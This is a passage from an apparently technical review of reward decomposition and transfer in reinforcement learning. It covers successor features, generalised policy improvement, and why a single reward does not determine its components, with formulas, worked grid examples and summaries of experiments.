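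That explanation could account for much of the result on the modified games too. An agent that begins with policies for finding sharks and divers has an advantage over one that begins with single joystick moves, whether or not anyone split the reward sensibly. To separate the two effects, one could give the new DQN several policies trained on the undivided reward, or continue training a DQN from the original game on the modified one. Grimm and Singh compared their agents only with the ordinary DQN. The old policies had also already been trained for ten million steps, a head start the ordinary DQN did not have.

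The test reused only the policies, so it is weak evidence about the components. It would not have revealed errors in the components that left the policies useful. It could also have failed even if the network had learned perfect components, because the DQNs might have learned poor policies.

Choosing among policies at every step can also make it hard to tell whether the learned policies helped. On the corner grid, the four controllable-factor policies are the four moves, so a DQN that chose among them would be playing the original game. It could learn any modified reward as well as an ordinary DQN, without gaining anything from the earlier training. For the same reason, better results with eight policies than with two may partly come from having more moves to choose from.

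The choice of modification also favoured the method, because the learned components already divided the screen by region and the test changed the reward by region. If one old policy leads to the region that still gives reward, the new DQN only has to learn which policy that is. A change that rewarded rescuing divers but not shooting sharks would have been harder if each regional component contained some of both. The decomposition of Seaquest in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* would probably suit that change better, because one of its components mostly covers rescuing divers and refilling oxygen and the other mostly covers sharks.

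Grimm and Singh also produced four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score. They chose it by the original score, before the reward changed, so they did not select for good results on the test. Each learning curve for the new agents averages four runs that start from this one decomposition. The curves therefore show what the best of four decompositions can do, and someone who trained only one could end up with a collapsed component.

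### States that paid nothing

Two further consequences follow from the method's formulas, although Grimm and Singh draw neither of them. One concerns states that originally paid no reward.

Write σᵢ(s) for the share of the reward that the network gives to component i in state s, so that Rᵢ(s) = R(s)σᵢ(s). When training changes a parameter θ of the reward network, the component changes at the rate

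∂Rᵢ(s)/∂θ = R(s) × ∂σᵢ(s)/∂θ.

If R(s) is zero, the right-hand side is zero. The training signal sums these terms over the states that the policies visit, so a state with zero reward adds nothing to it, however often the agent passes through. The network still outputs shares for that state, but it extrapolates them from states with nonzero reward.

On the corner grid this applies to 21 of the 25 squares. Suppose the designers add one point of reward at the centre, which the old components cannot express. If they instead keep the shares and multiply them by the new reward, the components will add up to the new total, but they would do so whatever the shares were. One network might give each component a quarter of the new point, while another that splits the corner rewards identically might give nearly all of it to the top-left component.

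Extrapolation can sometimes be useful. If a new kind of shark appeared in Seaquest and looked much like the old ones, the network might well assign its reward to the same component. But the score is not evidence that it would, and nobody could check this from the original reward. The masked games avoided the problem because a mask leaves reward only in states that already had it.

### Independence after a mask

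The other consequence concerns whether components stay independently obtainable after a mask. Let m(s) be 1 where the reward still counts and 0 elsewhere, so that each component becomes m(s)Rᵢ(s). If the original reward is never negative, then neither is any component, and the mask can only lower it:

0 ≤ m(s)Rᵢ(s) ≤ Rᵢ(s).

The same inequality holds for the discounted sum along any path. So if the agent keeps its old policies, the policy for one component cannot collect more of another component than it did before. This applies to Grimm and Singh's test, where the old policies stayed fixed and the clipped rewards were never negative.

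The guarantee no longer holds once the agent learns new policies for the masked components. An example is a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, in which every trip starts on square 2 and ends when the agent reaches either end. Component A gives 1 point at each end, and component B gives 1 point the first time the agent reaches square 4. The best policy for A takes one step left and collects 0.9 of A (with γ = 0.9). The best policy for B walks to square 4 and stays there. Neither policy collects any of the other component, so the two components are independently obtainable.

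Suppose we now mask the reward on square 1. The old policy for A still steps left and collects nothing. The new best policy for A walks right to square 5, where it collects 0.73 of A, but it has to cross square 4, where it collects 0.81 of B. It therefore collects more of B than of A, even though the mask added no reward and left B unchanged. Independence depends on which states give reward as well as on how the rewards are grouped, so components that were independent under the old reward can lose their independence under the new one.

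### Stronger results for independent policies

Other researchers have shown that independence is very useful for reuse when an agent has it. Alver and Precup (2021), in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates*, asked which policies an agent should learn if its later reward could be any weighted sum of a fixed list of features. Their agent combines its stored policies by generalised policy improvement. In each state, it evaluates every stored policy under the new reward and takes the action with the highest value under any of them.

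They prove that n policies are enough for the infinitely many possible weightings of n features, provided each policy collects its own feature and none of the others. The proof also requires that moves have no random outcomes and that each feature is either zero or a fixed positive amount. It counts total reward without discounting, so how long the agent takes does not matter. The corner grid would not qualify because of its random jump.

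Alver and Precup define an independent policy more strictly than Grimm and Singh's method requires. Grimm and Singh shape the components so that their best policies tend to stay apart, but each policy is neither rewarded nor penalised for collecting the other components, so it will collect any that are on its way. Alver and Precup train each policy with a positive weight on one feature and negative weights on the rest, so it avoids the others.

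They tested the difference on a 10x10 grid with red and green items. One agent had two policies that each sought one colour and avoided the other. A second agent's two policies each sought one colour and ignored the other. The first agent did well on all 17 weightings, while the second failed when one colour was rewarded and the other penalised. This suggests that policies like Grimm and Singh's would do badly if a reward's sign were reversed, a case their masks did not cover.

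Alver and Precup also tried rewards that no single weighting can express. In one task the agent had to collect all the items of one colour before the other, and in another it had to collect whichever colour was more common. A new learner chose a weighting in each state, and generalised policy improvement used that weighting to choose a move. A mask is similar, since it in effect weights the components differently in different places. With the policies that avoided the other colour, the learner matched the final score of an ordinary DQN. It also learned faster and reached a higher final score than with the policies that ignored the other colour. This is better evidence that independence helps than the Atari comparison, because only the stored policies differed between the two versions of the learner.

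A follow-up, *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins, Singh and colleagues, 2019), drops the reward from the first stage of training. The method divides the range of each environment feature, such as an object's horizontal position, into bins and trains one policy to bring the feature into each bin. If the agent can control every feature without disturbing the others, k features with m bins each need only km policies, and by combining them the agent can reach at least (m + 1)ᵏ different goals, including goals that leave some features unspecified. With six features and nine bins each, 54 policies cover a million goals. The guarantee is only that the agent will eventually reach the goal, and it excludes tasks that have to be done in a particular order, such as cooking a meal.

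They tested this in a simple world where an agent can drag a circle and a square around a room. The six features were the coordinates of the agent and the two objects. These features do not quite meet the theorem's condition, since the agent has to move to drag anything, but the method still solved most tasks within about 50,000 learning steps. A DQN that learned each task from scratch typically needed more than 400,000. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with rotated mixtures of them, which contain the same information, the advantage was much smaller.

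So how an agent divides up its environment can greatly affect what it can reuse. But neither group's agents found the division in a reward. Alver and Precup defined one feature for each colour of item, and Grimm and colleagues gave their agent the true coordinates.

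## The case that components must be learned from several rewards

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for every coffee it collects and 1 point for every meal. Nothing in that reward separates coffee from meals. In a second task, the agent still earns a point for each coffee but loses one for each meal. Half the sum of the two rewards is the reward for coffee, and half the first reward minus half the second is the reward for meals.

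Barreto and colleagues build on this idea with agents that learn from many rewards in the same environment and treat each new reward as a mixture of the ones they already know. An agent that has seen only one reward can form only multiples of it, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policy is best. To divide a single reward further, Grimm and Singh had to add their own requirement that the parts be independently obtainable. With several rewards, the differences between them show where to divide.

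### Successor features

Suppose that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of d features, which are functions of the state:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

One feature might be 1 when the agent reaches coffee and 0 elsewhere. Only the weights change from task to task. This assumption alone doesn't restrict the possible rewards, because any reward fits the formula if it is itself one of the features. Generalising to the next reward requires features that fit that reward too.

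Let Q(s, a, π) be the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Putting the weighted sum into the definition gives

Q(s, a, π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]
= w₁E[φ₁(s₀) + γφ₁(s₁) + …] + … + w_dE[φ_d(s₀) + γφ_d(s₁) + …]
= w₁ψ₁(s, a, π) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a, π).

The numbers ψ₁ to ψ_d are the successor features of the policy. They depend on the dynamics and on what the agent does, but the weights are outside the expectations. When the reward changes, the agent multiplies the same successor features by the new weights and adds up the results (an inner product). This gives the exact value of the old policy under the new reward, without further experience of the environment.

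If the features are the components of a reward, the successor features are the component values from earlier sections, worked out separately for each first action. An agent can learn them with any method for learning values, because each one satisfies the usual equation with φᵢ in place of the reward:

ψᵢ(s, a, π) = φᵢ(s) + γE[ψᵢ(s′, π(s′), π)].

An agent that doesn't know the new weights can estimate them by regressing the rewards it observes on the features, which is usually much easier than learning a policy.

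For example, an agent might walk along a corridor of five squares with coffee at the left end and food at the right. Each trip starts on one of the three middle squares and ends when the agent reaches either end. The agent has stored two policies, one that always walks to the coffee and one that always walks to the food. With γ = 0.9, the successor features for square 2, next to the coffee, are as follows.

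| First step from square 2 | Then follow the coffee policy | Then follow the food policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left | coffee 0.9, food 0 | coffee 0.9, food 0 |
| Right | coffee 0.729, food 0 | coffee 0, food 0.729 |

The two entries for a step left are the same because that step ends the trip. If coffee is worth 1 point and food is worth 2, stepping right and carrying on to the food is worth (1 × 0) + (2 × 0.729) = 1.46, while stepping left is worth 0.9. The agent should therefore step right, away from the coffee.

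### Generalised policy improvement

The agent in the corridor has just used generalised policy improvement, the rule that Alver and Precup's agents followed. In symbols, the new policy π chooses in each state the action a that maximises

maxᵢ Q(s, a, πᵢ),

where π₁ to πₙ are the stored policies and all the values use the new reward.

Barreto and colleagues prove that this never does worse than the best of the old policies, apart from errors in the estimates. If every estimated value is within ε of the true one, then for every state and action

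Q(s, a, π) ≥ maxᵢ Q(s, a, πᵢ) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

The theorem holds because the agent's first action is at least as good as the one the best stored policy would take. The agent could then follow that policy to the end, but it chooses again in the next state, and if the values are exact, the new choice cannot make the outcome worse. The same argument applies at every step. The error term grows with 1/(1 − γ) because errors in the values can lead the agent to choose badly again at each step.

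The combined policy can also be better than all the old ones. If coffee and food are both worth 1 point, the coffee policy collects 0.9 from square 2 and 0.729 from square 4, and the food policy does the reverse. The combined policy walks to the nearer end and collects 0.9 from either square.

The result is more surprising when coffee and food each give a reward of −1. Each stored policy leads straight to a penalty. But from square 2, the agent steps right, because it estimates a return of −0.9 for stepping left into the penalty and −0.729 for stepping right, which delays it. From the middle square, it prefers whichever old policy would take longest to reach an end, so it moves to square 2 or square 4, where the same comparison sends it back. The agent moves back and forth forever and never receives a penalty, which is the best possible result, even though neither stored policy was good at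 avoiding anything.

### Old rewards as features

Someone still has to supply the features that the theory uses. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) shows that the rewards of past tasks can be used as the features instead.

Suppose the agent has trained on D tasks whose rewards are all weighted sums of d unknown features. Stack the D rewards into a vector r and the weights into a matrix W with one row per task, so that r = Wφ. If at least d of the tasks have linearly independent weights, meaning that none of them is a mixture of the others, the equation can be turned round:

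φ = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀr.

Every feature is then a weighted sum of old rewards, and so is every reward the features can express. In the opening example, r₁ gives 1 for coffee and 1 for food, while r₂ gives 1 for coffee and −1 for food. A new reward of 2 for coffee and 3 for food is 2.5r₁ − 0.5r₂. The agent can represent it without working out a separate reward for coffee.

On this view, an agent can use any set of rewards with the right span and does not need to find one correct decomposition. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) makes the general point that the values and policies successor features recover depend only on the span of the features. Coffee and food are no better as a basis than their sum and difference, provided the agent computes the policies for whatever mixture it needs. If it keeps only one policy per feature, the choice of features does matter, as Grimm, Higgins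 and colleagues showed in experiments with rotated coordinates.

Barreto and colleagues also had a practical reason for using rewards. When an agent learns its features and successor features together, each change to the features makes the successor features out of date, and the features in turn depend on the data that the policies collect. They found this unstable in practice. Rewards are observable, so the agent can learn from them directly, and the successor features become the values of each old policy under each old reward. Four tasks, for example, give four policies with four values each.

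### What the transfer bound guarantees

The 2018 paper also proves a bound for rewards outside the span. Let r be the new reward and r̂ a reward inside the span that approximates it, which the agent uses to evaluate its old policies. The agent has optimal policies for the trained rewards r₁ to rₙ and combines them by generalised policy improvement. Its loss, compared with the best possible policy for r, is at most

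2/(1 − γ) × (‖r − r̂‖ + minⱼ ‖r̂ − rⱼ‖ + ε).

The double bars stand for the largest difference between two rewards across all states and actions. The first term is the distance from the new reward to its stand-in, the second is the distance from the stand-in to the nearest trained task, and ε is again the error in the value estimates.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the two distances are 0.05 and 0.1, and the error is 0.01. The loss is then at most 20 × 0.16 = 3.2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the best the agent could collect is 9, it is guaranteed at least 9 − 3.2 = 5.8. If the best it could collect is 3, the bound is uninformative, because the agent could not lose more than 3 anyway.

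As a share of the maximum return, the bound is twice the sum of the three terms, whatever the discount factor, so it is uninformative once they add up to 0.5. This happens easily because a single state can make the distance large. Adding a point at the centre of the corner grid puts the new reward at a distance of at least 1 from every mixture of the corner rewards. Masking the right half of the grid also makes the bound uninformative. The masked reward lies inside the span of the four corner rewards, so the first distance is zero, but it differs by one point in some corner from each reward given at only one corner. In the corridor, an agent trained on coffee alone and food alone behaves perfectly when both become penalties, even though the bound gives no useful guarantee.

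The bound also gives weaker support for learning from several rewards than it first appears to. The two distances together can never be smaller than the distance from the new reward to the nearest trained one, and a lemma in the earlier paper already gives the same guarantee to an agent that just follows the policy for that nearest task. Training on more rewards does help, because it makes a near neighbour more likely, but the bound doesn't account for the benefit of mixing policies or of having features that fit the new reward exactly. The theorem on generalised policy improvement accounts for some of the benefit of mixing. Experiments are needed to measure how much an agent gains in practice.

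*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier bound to tasks whose dynamics also differ, adding terms that are zero when the dynamics are the same.

### Two hundred and fifty rewards in four rooms

The first test, in the 2016 paper, was a navigation game. An agent moved through four rooms towards a goal worth 1 point. The rooms held 12 objects of three classes, and the agent collected any object it touched, for a reward that depended on the object's class. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew new rewards for the three classes at random between −1 and 1, so an object worth seeking in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Each run consisted of 250 such tasks in a row, and the results are averages over 30 runs.

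One version of the agent had the correct features, with one for each class of object and one for the goal. Other versions learned their features from the rewards of the first 20 tasks. They trained a small neural network with a shared hidden layer and a separate output for each task, then used the hidden layer as the features for the remaining 230 tasks.

All versions of the agent with successor features collected more than twice as much reward on average as an agent that used probabilistic policy reuse, an older method. The policy-reuse agent collected about twice as much as one that learned every task from scratch. The first comparison matters more because the policy-reuse agent also kept all its old policies. At the start of each attempt it picked one, favouring those that had scored well, and followed it for part of the time. Old policies alone therefore account for less than half of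 what the agents with successor features achieved. Grimm and Singh's Atari test had no comparison with an agent that reused old policies.

Barreto and colleagues also tested the agent without generalised policy improvement, leaving it with only the successor features of its most recent policy. This agent still performed better than policy reuse at first but ended at the same level, so most of the lasting advantage came from combining policies.

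The learned features did at least as well as the correct ones, and reached good performance sooner. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to learn from at every step, whereas the correct features are zero until the agent touches an object. In a further test of the version with the correct features, they added random noise and objects that never gave any reward, and performance fell gradually.

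This is good evidence that features learned from several rewards carry over to later ones, including ones with reversed signs, but the setting was favourable. The agents knew when the task changed, and their input included a detector showing which object they were touching, from which the correct features can be computed exactly. All 250 rewards were weighted sums of the same four features, so no later task rewarded anything new, and 20 random tasks are plenty to cover four dimensions.

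### Four targets out of twelve

The second test in the same paper used a simulated robot arm with two joints and 12 target positions. The reward at each step was higher the closer the tip of the arm was to the current target. The agent trained on four targets, for 200,000 steps each, and Barreto and colleagues measured its performance on all 12. As it learned one target, it also improved on the others, including the eight it never trained on.

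The researchers used the distances to all 12 targets as features, which gave the agent everything it needed to express the test rewards. The result therefore shows only that four policies can be enough for eight new weightings of those features. The rewards of the four training tasks could not have replaced the features, because the distance to a new point is not generally a weighted sum of the distances to four others. If the reward had used squared distance, four targets would have been enough, as long as they did not all lie on one line or circle. How many rewards an agent needs depends on their mathematical form, which the agent may not know in advance.

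### A room with televisions and hats

The 2018 experiment used old rewards as features in a much harder environment. The agent saw a three-dimensional room as a stream of small images from its own viewpoint. The room contained five televisions, five balls, five hats and five balloons. The agent collected an object by touching it, and another of the same type then appeared somewhere else. Each episode lasted a minute.

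Each of the four training tasks gave one point for one type of object and nothing for the rest. Of the nine test tasks, some had only positive rewards, some had only negative rewards, and some had both. On each test task, the basic version of the agent learned only four weights.

The basic agent had a good policy almost at once. The two agents it was compared with had the same network design but had to learn to act in each new task. One kept everything the network had learned about interpreting images and went on adjusting it, and the other started from nothing. In some tasks they caught up with the basic agent or overtook it after many millions of steps. Barreto and colleagues also tested a version of their own agent that used the old policies while it learned a new one for the task. This version did best in almost all of the tasks.

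The tasks with penalties are the most interesting because the agent had never experienced a negative reward. It still did well on them, in some cases considerably better than its competitors. As in the corridor, policies for seeking things contained enough information to avoid them, but not all the information that would have helped. When the agent could also learn a new policy, it hardly used that policy in tasks with only positive rewards, but in tasks with penalties it gradually came to rely mostly on the new policy, and its scores rose.

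To test rewards outside the span, the researchers replaced the training tasks with a set that always gave the same reward for the third and fourth types of object. They then tested the agent on tasks that rewarded those two types differently, which no combination of its training rewards could express. Performance dropped in some of these tasks, but not much overall. This is much better than the bound guarantees, although the new rewards still concerned objects the agent knew. A good span is not sufficient either. Barreto and colleagues point out that if every training reward had been negative, the span would have been the same, but the agent would have learned only to stand still.

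### When the same fit gives different features

Carvalho, Filos and colleagues (2023) say in *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* that the 2018 method had limited success without additional learning on the new task. They tried to improve on it by changing the network.

Their agent also discovers its features from reward. It receives the weights w of each training task and adjusts its features to reduce the squared error between the observed reward R and the weighted sum of the features, (R − w₁φ₁ − … − w_dφ_d)². Its network, however, consists of separate modules. Each module computes its own features and successor features from its own memory, and the modules exchange only limited information.

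One test of this used a grid world with four types of object. The agent trained on one type at a time and then had to collect some types while avoiding others. The modular agent performed nearly as well as an agent with hand-designed features. An ordinary network, trained with the same losses but without modules, did slightly worse when it only had to collect objects and much worse when it also had to avoid them. It often picked up every object, whatever the task.

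Both networks had predicted the training rewards about equally well, but the modular network was much more accurate on new weightings. When all four types of object gave a point, its average prediction error was 0.012 and the ordinary network's was 2.55. When one type carried a penalty and two others gave rewards, the errors were 0.0014 and 0.065, respectively.

This seriously qualifies the argument from span. The four training rewards were linearly independent, so in principle they determine the reward for every mixture. But the agent sees each reward only in the states it visits while working on that task. An agent rewarded for collecting hats mostly collects hats, and may have few chances to learn that the feature for balls should stay at zero when it picks one up. A network can fill such gaps in many ways that fit the training data equally well, and using modules seems to have resulted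 in a better one. Training on several rewards therefore narrows down the features, but which features the network learns also depends on the data and the network's design.

In a more varied game, where the agent moves forward constantly and dies if it hits a wall, no method, including the modular agent, did well when there were objects to avoid, because dodging them made the agents crash. In a third environment, the agents trained separately with monsters, with traps and with a restricted view, and then faced all three at once. Agents with successor features succeeded every time in a small room and 75% of the time in a larger one, against 60% for the best of the others. The ordinary version did as well as the modular one here.

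People may reuse what they know in a similar way. Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) studied how people respond to new reward weightings. *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* reports behavioural data in which people tended to solve new tasks by reusing solutions to earlier ones, as generalised policy improvement predicts. It contrasts this with a more flexible strategy, in which people would store the general form of a solution and fill in the details for each new case. The finding concerns which policies people reuse and leaves open how they learn to divide a reward into features.

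### Rewards that are not weighted sums

Designers may want a new reward that depends on old ones in a more complicated way. Suppose R₁ and R₂ are each 0 or 1 in every state, and the new reward is (R₁ + R₂)³. It is 1 where only one of the old rewards is 1, and 8 where both are.

*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach, which is to use the weighted sum closest to the new reward. Here that sum is 3R₁ + 3R₂, which gives 3 where the new reward is 1 and 6 where it is 8, an error of 2 wherever there is any reward. After rescaling so that the largest reward is 1, the error is 0.25. Under the 2018 bound, this error alone allows a loss of half the maximum return. The new reward equals R₁ + R₂ + 6R₁R₂, so it would be in the span if an earlier task had rewarded the combination. Adding more tasks that reward R₁ and R₂ in different proportions would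 not help, because their rewards are all weighted sums of R₁ and R₂.

Vora and Zhang (2025), in *Reward Adaptation Via Q-Manipulation*, assume that the new reward is a known function of the old ones and use the old values to rule out actions before the agent starts learning. For a sum with positive weights, the best policy for the total cannot collect more of any one reward than the best policy for that reward does, so the weighted sum of the old optimal values is an upper limit on the new value. For a lower limit, they take the policy that is best for one reward and assume that it does as badly as possible on all the others. They get these worst-case values by training the agent to minimise each old reward as well as to maximise it.

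The method then tightens both limits by repeatedly looking one step ahead. If the upper limit for one action falls below the lower limit for another, the agent can discard the first. Vora and Zhang prove that this never removes an optimal action if the initial limits are correct.

Vora and Zhang's main example shows that generalised policy improvement can miss the best option. In a grid, one square pays 1 dollar, another pays 1 euro, and a third pays 0.6 of each. An agent that wants both currencies should go to the third square, for a total of 1.2. But from more than a step away, the agent rates each move by where its old policies would lead next, and those lead only to the dollar and the euro squares. On this grid and on a racetrack, an agent that started from a combination of its old policies learned no faster than one that started from scratch, while Vora and Zhang's method was much faster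 than both.

For nonlinear rewards, they have no initial limits that are sure to be correct, so the agent may discard an action it needs. They tested the cubed sum (R₁ + R₂)³ in randomly generated environments, with 30 runs for each result. Their method was still more efficient than the alternatives, but by a smaller margin, which was slight in one setting.

The method requires the old reward functions and knowledge of which states can follow each action. In an environment without randomness, this is enough to plan the best policy directly, and in those cases the limits converged to the correct values before the agent had learned anything. The advantage therefore comes partly from knowledge of the environment. Still, this is a clear example of reward components carrying over as functions to a reward outside their span, with little contribution from the policies that came with them.

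### Choosing the training rewards

Learning components from several rewards requires choosing which rewards to train on. Training on every possible weighting of the features is infeasible, but a finite set of policies can be enough. Suppose three policies collect (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) of two features. Each is the best of the three for some non-negative weights in the new reward. A fourth policy that collects (4, 4) is never needed, because the (6, 6) policy scores at least as high under any such weights. Researchers call the smallest sufficient set a convex coverage set, and its size often grows exponentially with the number of features.

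*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can store fewer policies. A second learner chooses a weighting in each state, as in Alver and Precup's tests. The agent can then handle some new tasks by switching between two old policies at the right moment, instead of storing a third.

The method begins with one policy, trained for an arbitrary weighting. It then checks the weightings where the agent's existing policies tie, since a missing policy would show up most clearly there. For example, policies with values (10, 0) and (0, 10) tie at equal weights, where each scores 5 and a policy with values (6, 6) would score 6. If the agent cannot produce the best behaviour for such a weighting by switching between its policies, it trains a new one, and the search continues until no gaps remain. Alegre and colleagues prove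 that the resulting agent is optimal for every weighting in the range they consider, with no more policies than a convex coverage set contains. It can also solve some tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums. In their experiments, its lead over agents that use only generalised policy improvement grew with the number of features.

When there are many features, the choice of training rewards affects how well the agent learns. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and whose features come from those recordings, not from any reward. These agents usually train on feature weightings drawn at random from all directions. Bendib and colleagues argue that most of these weightings are nearly useless because they reward differences in behaviour that the environment does not allow.

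Their measure is how much the return varies from one policy to another under a given reward. If it hardly varies, the agent cannot tell good policies from bad ones. Averaged over random weightings of length 1, this variance is

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)/d,

where λ₁ to λ_d are the variances of the policies' discounted feature totals along d perpendicular directions. Suppose there are 100 features but behaviour can vary in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The average is then 0.05, and adding more features that behaviour cannot affect makes it smaller still.

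Their remedy is to take a stretch of recorded behaviour, add up its discounted features, scale the sum to length 1 and use it as the reward weights for a training task. No other weights of that length give the recorded stretch a higher discounted reward. Training on such tasks raised performance on new rewards by an average of 20% across several environments and methods.

Bendib and colleagues note that the test tasks in common benchmarks also tend to reward behaviour that an agent could plausibly show, such as running or jumping, which suits their approach. Their approach may handle penalties less well. If the features are counts of things collected, every weighting drawn from recorded behaviour is positive or zero, so the agent never trains on a reward that makes something worth avoiding. Features that can take negative values would lessen this problem. Alegre and colleagues also consider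 only non-negative weights. To cover reversed signs with their method, a designer would have to add the negative of each feature as a separate feature, which doubles the number of features.

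## Whether one reward determines its components

An agent trained on several rewards can compare them to learn how to split a reward into components. With a single reward, the only requirement is that the components add up to the total. For two components on the corner grid, this gives 25 equations in 50 unknowns.

If r₁ and r₂ add up to the reward, so do r₁ + f and r₂ − f, where f can be any function. The two useless decompositions from Grimm and Singh's paper are examples of this. Setting f = r₂ puts the whole reward into one component, and setting f = (r₂ − r₁)/2 gives each component half. Lin and colleagues, who developed RD2, describe a less obvious case, in which the first component is the whole reward plus some function of the agent's position and the second is minus that function. Neither component is zero, but the second only cancels part of the first.

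### What a reweighting reveals

Neither team works out what happens to such components when the reward changes, but the answer follows from the definitions. If designers give the components new weights w₁ and w₂, the new reward is

w₁(r₁ + f) + w₂(r₂ − f) = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + (w₁ − w₂)f.

The last term is the error. It vanishes when the weights are equal, so nothing in the original training can expose it.

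For example, suppose an agent starts each trip in a hall. It can enter a room with coffee or a room with food, either directly or by stepping onto a balcony first, and entering either room ends the trip. Coffee and food are worth 1 point each, and γ = 0.9. The natural decomposition has one component for coffee and one for food. Another decomposition sets f = 2.7 for stepping onto the balcony, which adds 2.7 points to the coffee component for that move and subtracts 2.7 from the food component. Under the original reward, both decompositions give every route the same total value, which is 1 point for a direct route and 0.9 for a route over the balcony.

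Suppose the designers double the weight on coffee. The direct route to the coffee is now worth 2 points and the detour 1.8. With the odd decomposition, the agent rates the detour at 2.7 + 1.8 = 4.5 and takes it. It loses only 0.2 points because the building is small. But f can be arbitrarily large, and in a larger building an agent could go arbitrarily far out of its way to collect it.

### When the difference is harmless

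Suppose f also includes a charge of 3 points for leaving the balcony. The charge comes one step after the bonus, so it counts for 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the two cancel. This is an example of potential-based shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, with zero for states that end the trip, and each move from s to s′ earns

f(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here Φ is 3 on the balcony and 0 elsewhere. Along any path the terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits Andrew Ng and co-authors with a 1999 proof that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every Markov decision process. If f is a shaping term, then (w₁ − w₂)f is too, so f does not change the optimal policies under any reweighting.

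The component values still change. An agent on the balcony that is about to fetch coffee expects −2 points from the coffee component and +3 from the food component. Someone who read these values to identify the agent's goal, as Byrnes proposed, would conclude that the goal was food.

Shaping is also the only kind of f that is safe whatever the true components are. Suppose coffee and food are worth nothing. Every policy is then equally good under any weights, but the agent will choose by (w₁ − w₂)f alone. The agent is sure not to go wrong only if f also makes every policy equally good from every state, and only functions that equal a shaping term when averaged over the possible next states do this. Other functions can be harmless by luck. For example, a balcony bonus of 0.1 with no exit charge would leave the direct route to the coffee ahead, by 2 points to 1.9.

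Masking and reweighting the reward together can cause harm even when f is a shaping term. Masking alone is harmless because f still cancels in the total wherever the reward is kept. With both changes, the error is (w₁ − w₂)mf, where m is 1 for moves that still count and 0 for the rest, and mf need not be a shaping term. Suppose the designers reward only moves that start in the hall. This keeps the balcony bonus and removes the exit penalty. The table shows how the agent rates each route when coffee has double weight.

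| Route from the hall | Natural components | Balcony bonus | Bonus and exit charge | Natural components, masked | Bonus and exit charge, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Food | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Balcony, then coffee | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Balcony, then food | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 |

In the last column the agent prefers the balcony, where it will earn nothing.

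Grimm and Singh's network could not learn this particular f, because the network's components are shares of the total reward, which is zero on the balcony. The network could still divide the points for coffee and food in any proportion. Only the requirement that components be independently obtainable rules out equal shares. Every method that learns components from one total needs a requirement of this kind.

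### Separating the returns

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* looks for components that favour different actions. It builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent estimates the probability of each possible return rather than only the average. The network produces one distribution for each component and combines them as if they were independent. For instance, if two components each return 0 or 1 with equal probability, the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. Real components are seldom independent, since time spent on one often leaves less time for the other. But a version of the network that allowed for dependence performed much worse, perhaps because it had more to learn from the same data.

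An additional training term pushes the components apart. In each state, the program finds the action that each component favours and compares the distributions of total return that would follow. The more they differ, the better the score. The component rewards themselves come last. If Zᵢ is the return of component i now and Zᵢ′ its return from the next step on, then

Rᵢ = Zᵢ − γZᵢ′.

The paper calls these rewards "arbitrary" because the agent only ever observes their sum. In the balcony example, suppose the network raises one component's returns for every action in state s by k(s) and lowers the other's by the same amount. The total and the action each component favours stay the same, so the training objective has the same value for both versions. But the component rewards change by k(s) − γk(s′), which is a shaping term. The method therefore leaves the component rewards undetermined at least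 up to shaping terms, which are harmless under reweighting but can do damage when a mask is applied.

On six Atari games, agents with two or three components learned significantly better than Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN. Three components did better than two in Seaquest and UpNDown, which have more complicated rules, but not in Gopher or Asterix. Performance also dropped when the researchers removed the term that pushes the components apart. These results are good evidence that splitting the return helps an agent learn the original game, but they provide little evidence about reuse, because the original game never requires unequal weights.

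### Few features, and different ones

RD2 makes an assumption about the state instead of the policies. Each component should depend on as little information as possible, and no component should use only features that another component also uses. Lin and colleagues explain this with a game whose features are the positions of the agent, the monster and the treasure. Splitting the reward into equal halves fails because both halves need all three positions. Adding a function of the agent's position to the whole reward and making the negative of that function the second component also fails, because the first component already uses the agent's position. In the best decomposition, one component depends on the agent and the treasure, and the other on the agent and the monster.

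For each component, the network learns a filter that assigns every feature a number between 0 and 1. Training favours accurate predictions of the total, small filters, and filters that let through features the others exclude. Trained only on the total, the network found the intended features and predicted both components well. The last two columns below are a further calculation from its predictions, for a new reward in which the treasure counts double.

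| Event | True treasure, monster | Predicted treasure, monster | Predicted total | New reward, predicted | New reward, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2, 0 | 1.85, 0.13 | 1.99 | 3.83 | 4 |
| Monster only | 0, −2 | −0.14, −1.86 | −2.00 | −2.14 | −2 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0.11, −0.15 | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Both at once | 2, −2 | 1.92, −1.84 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 2 |

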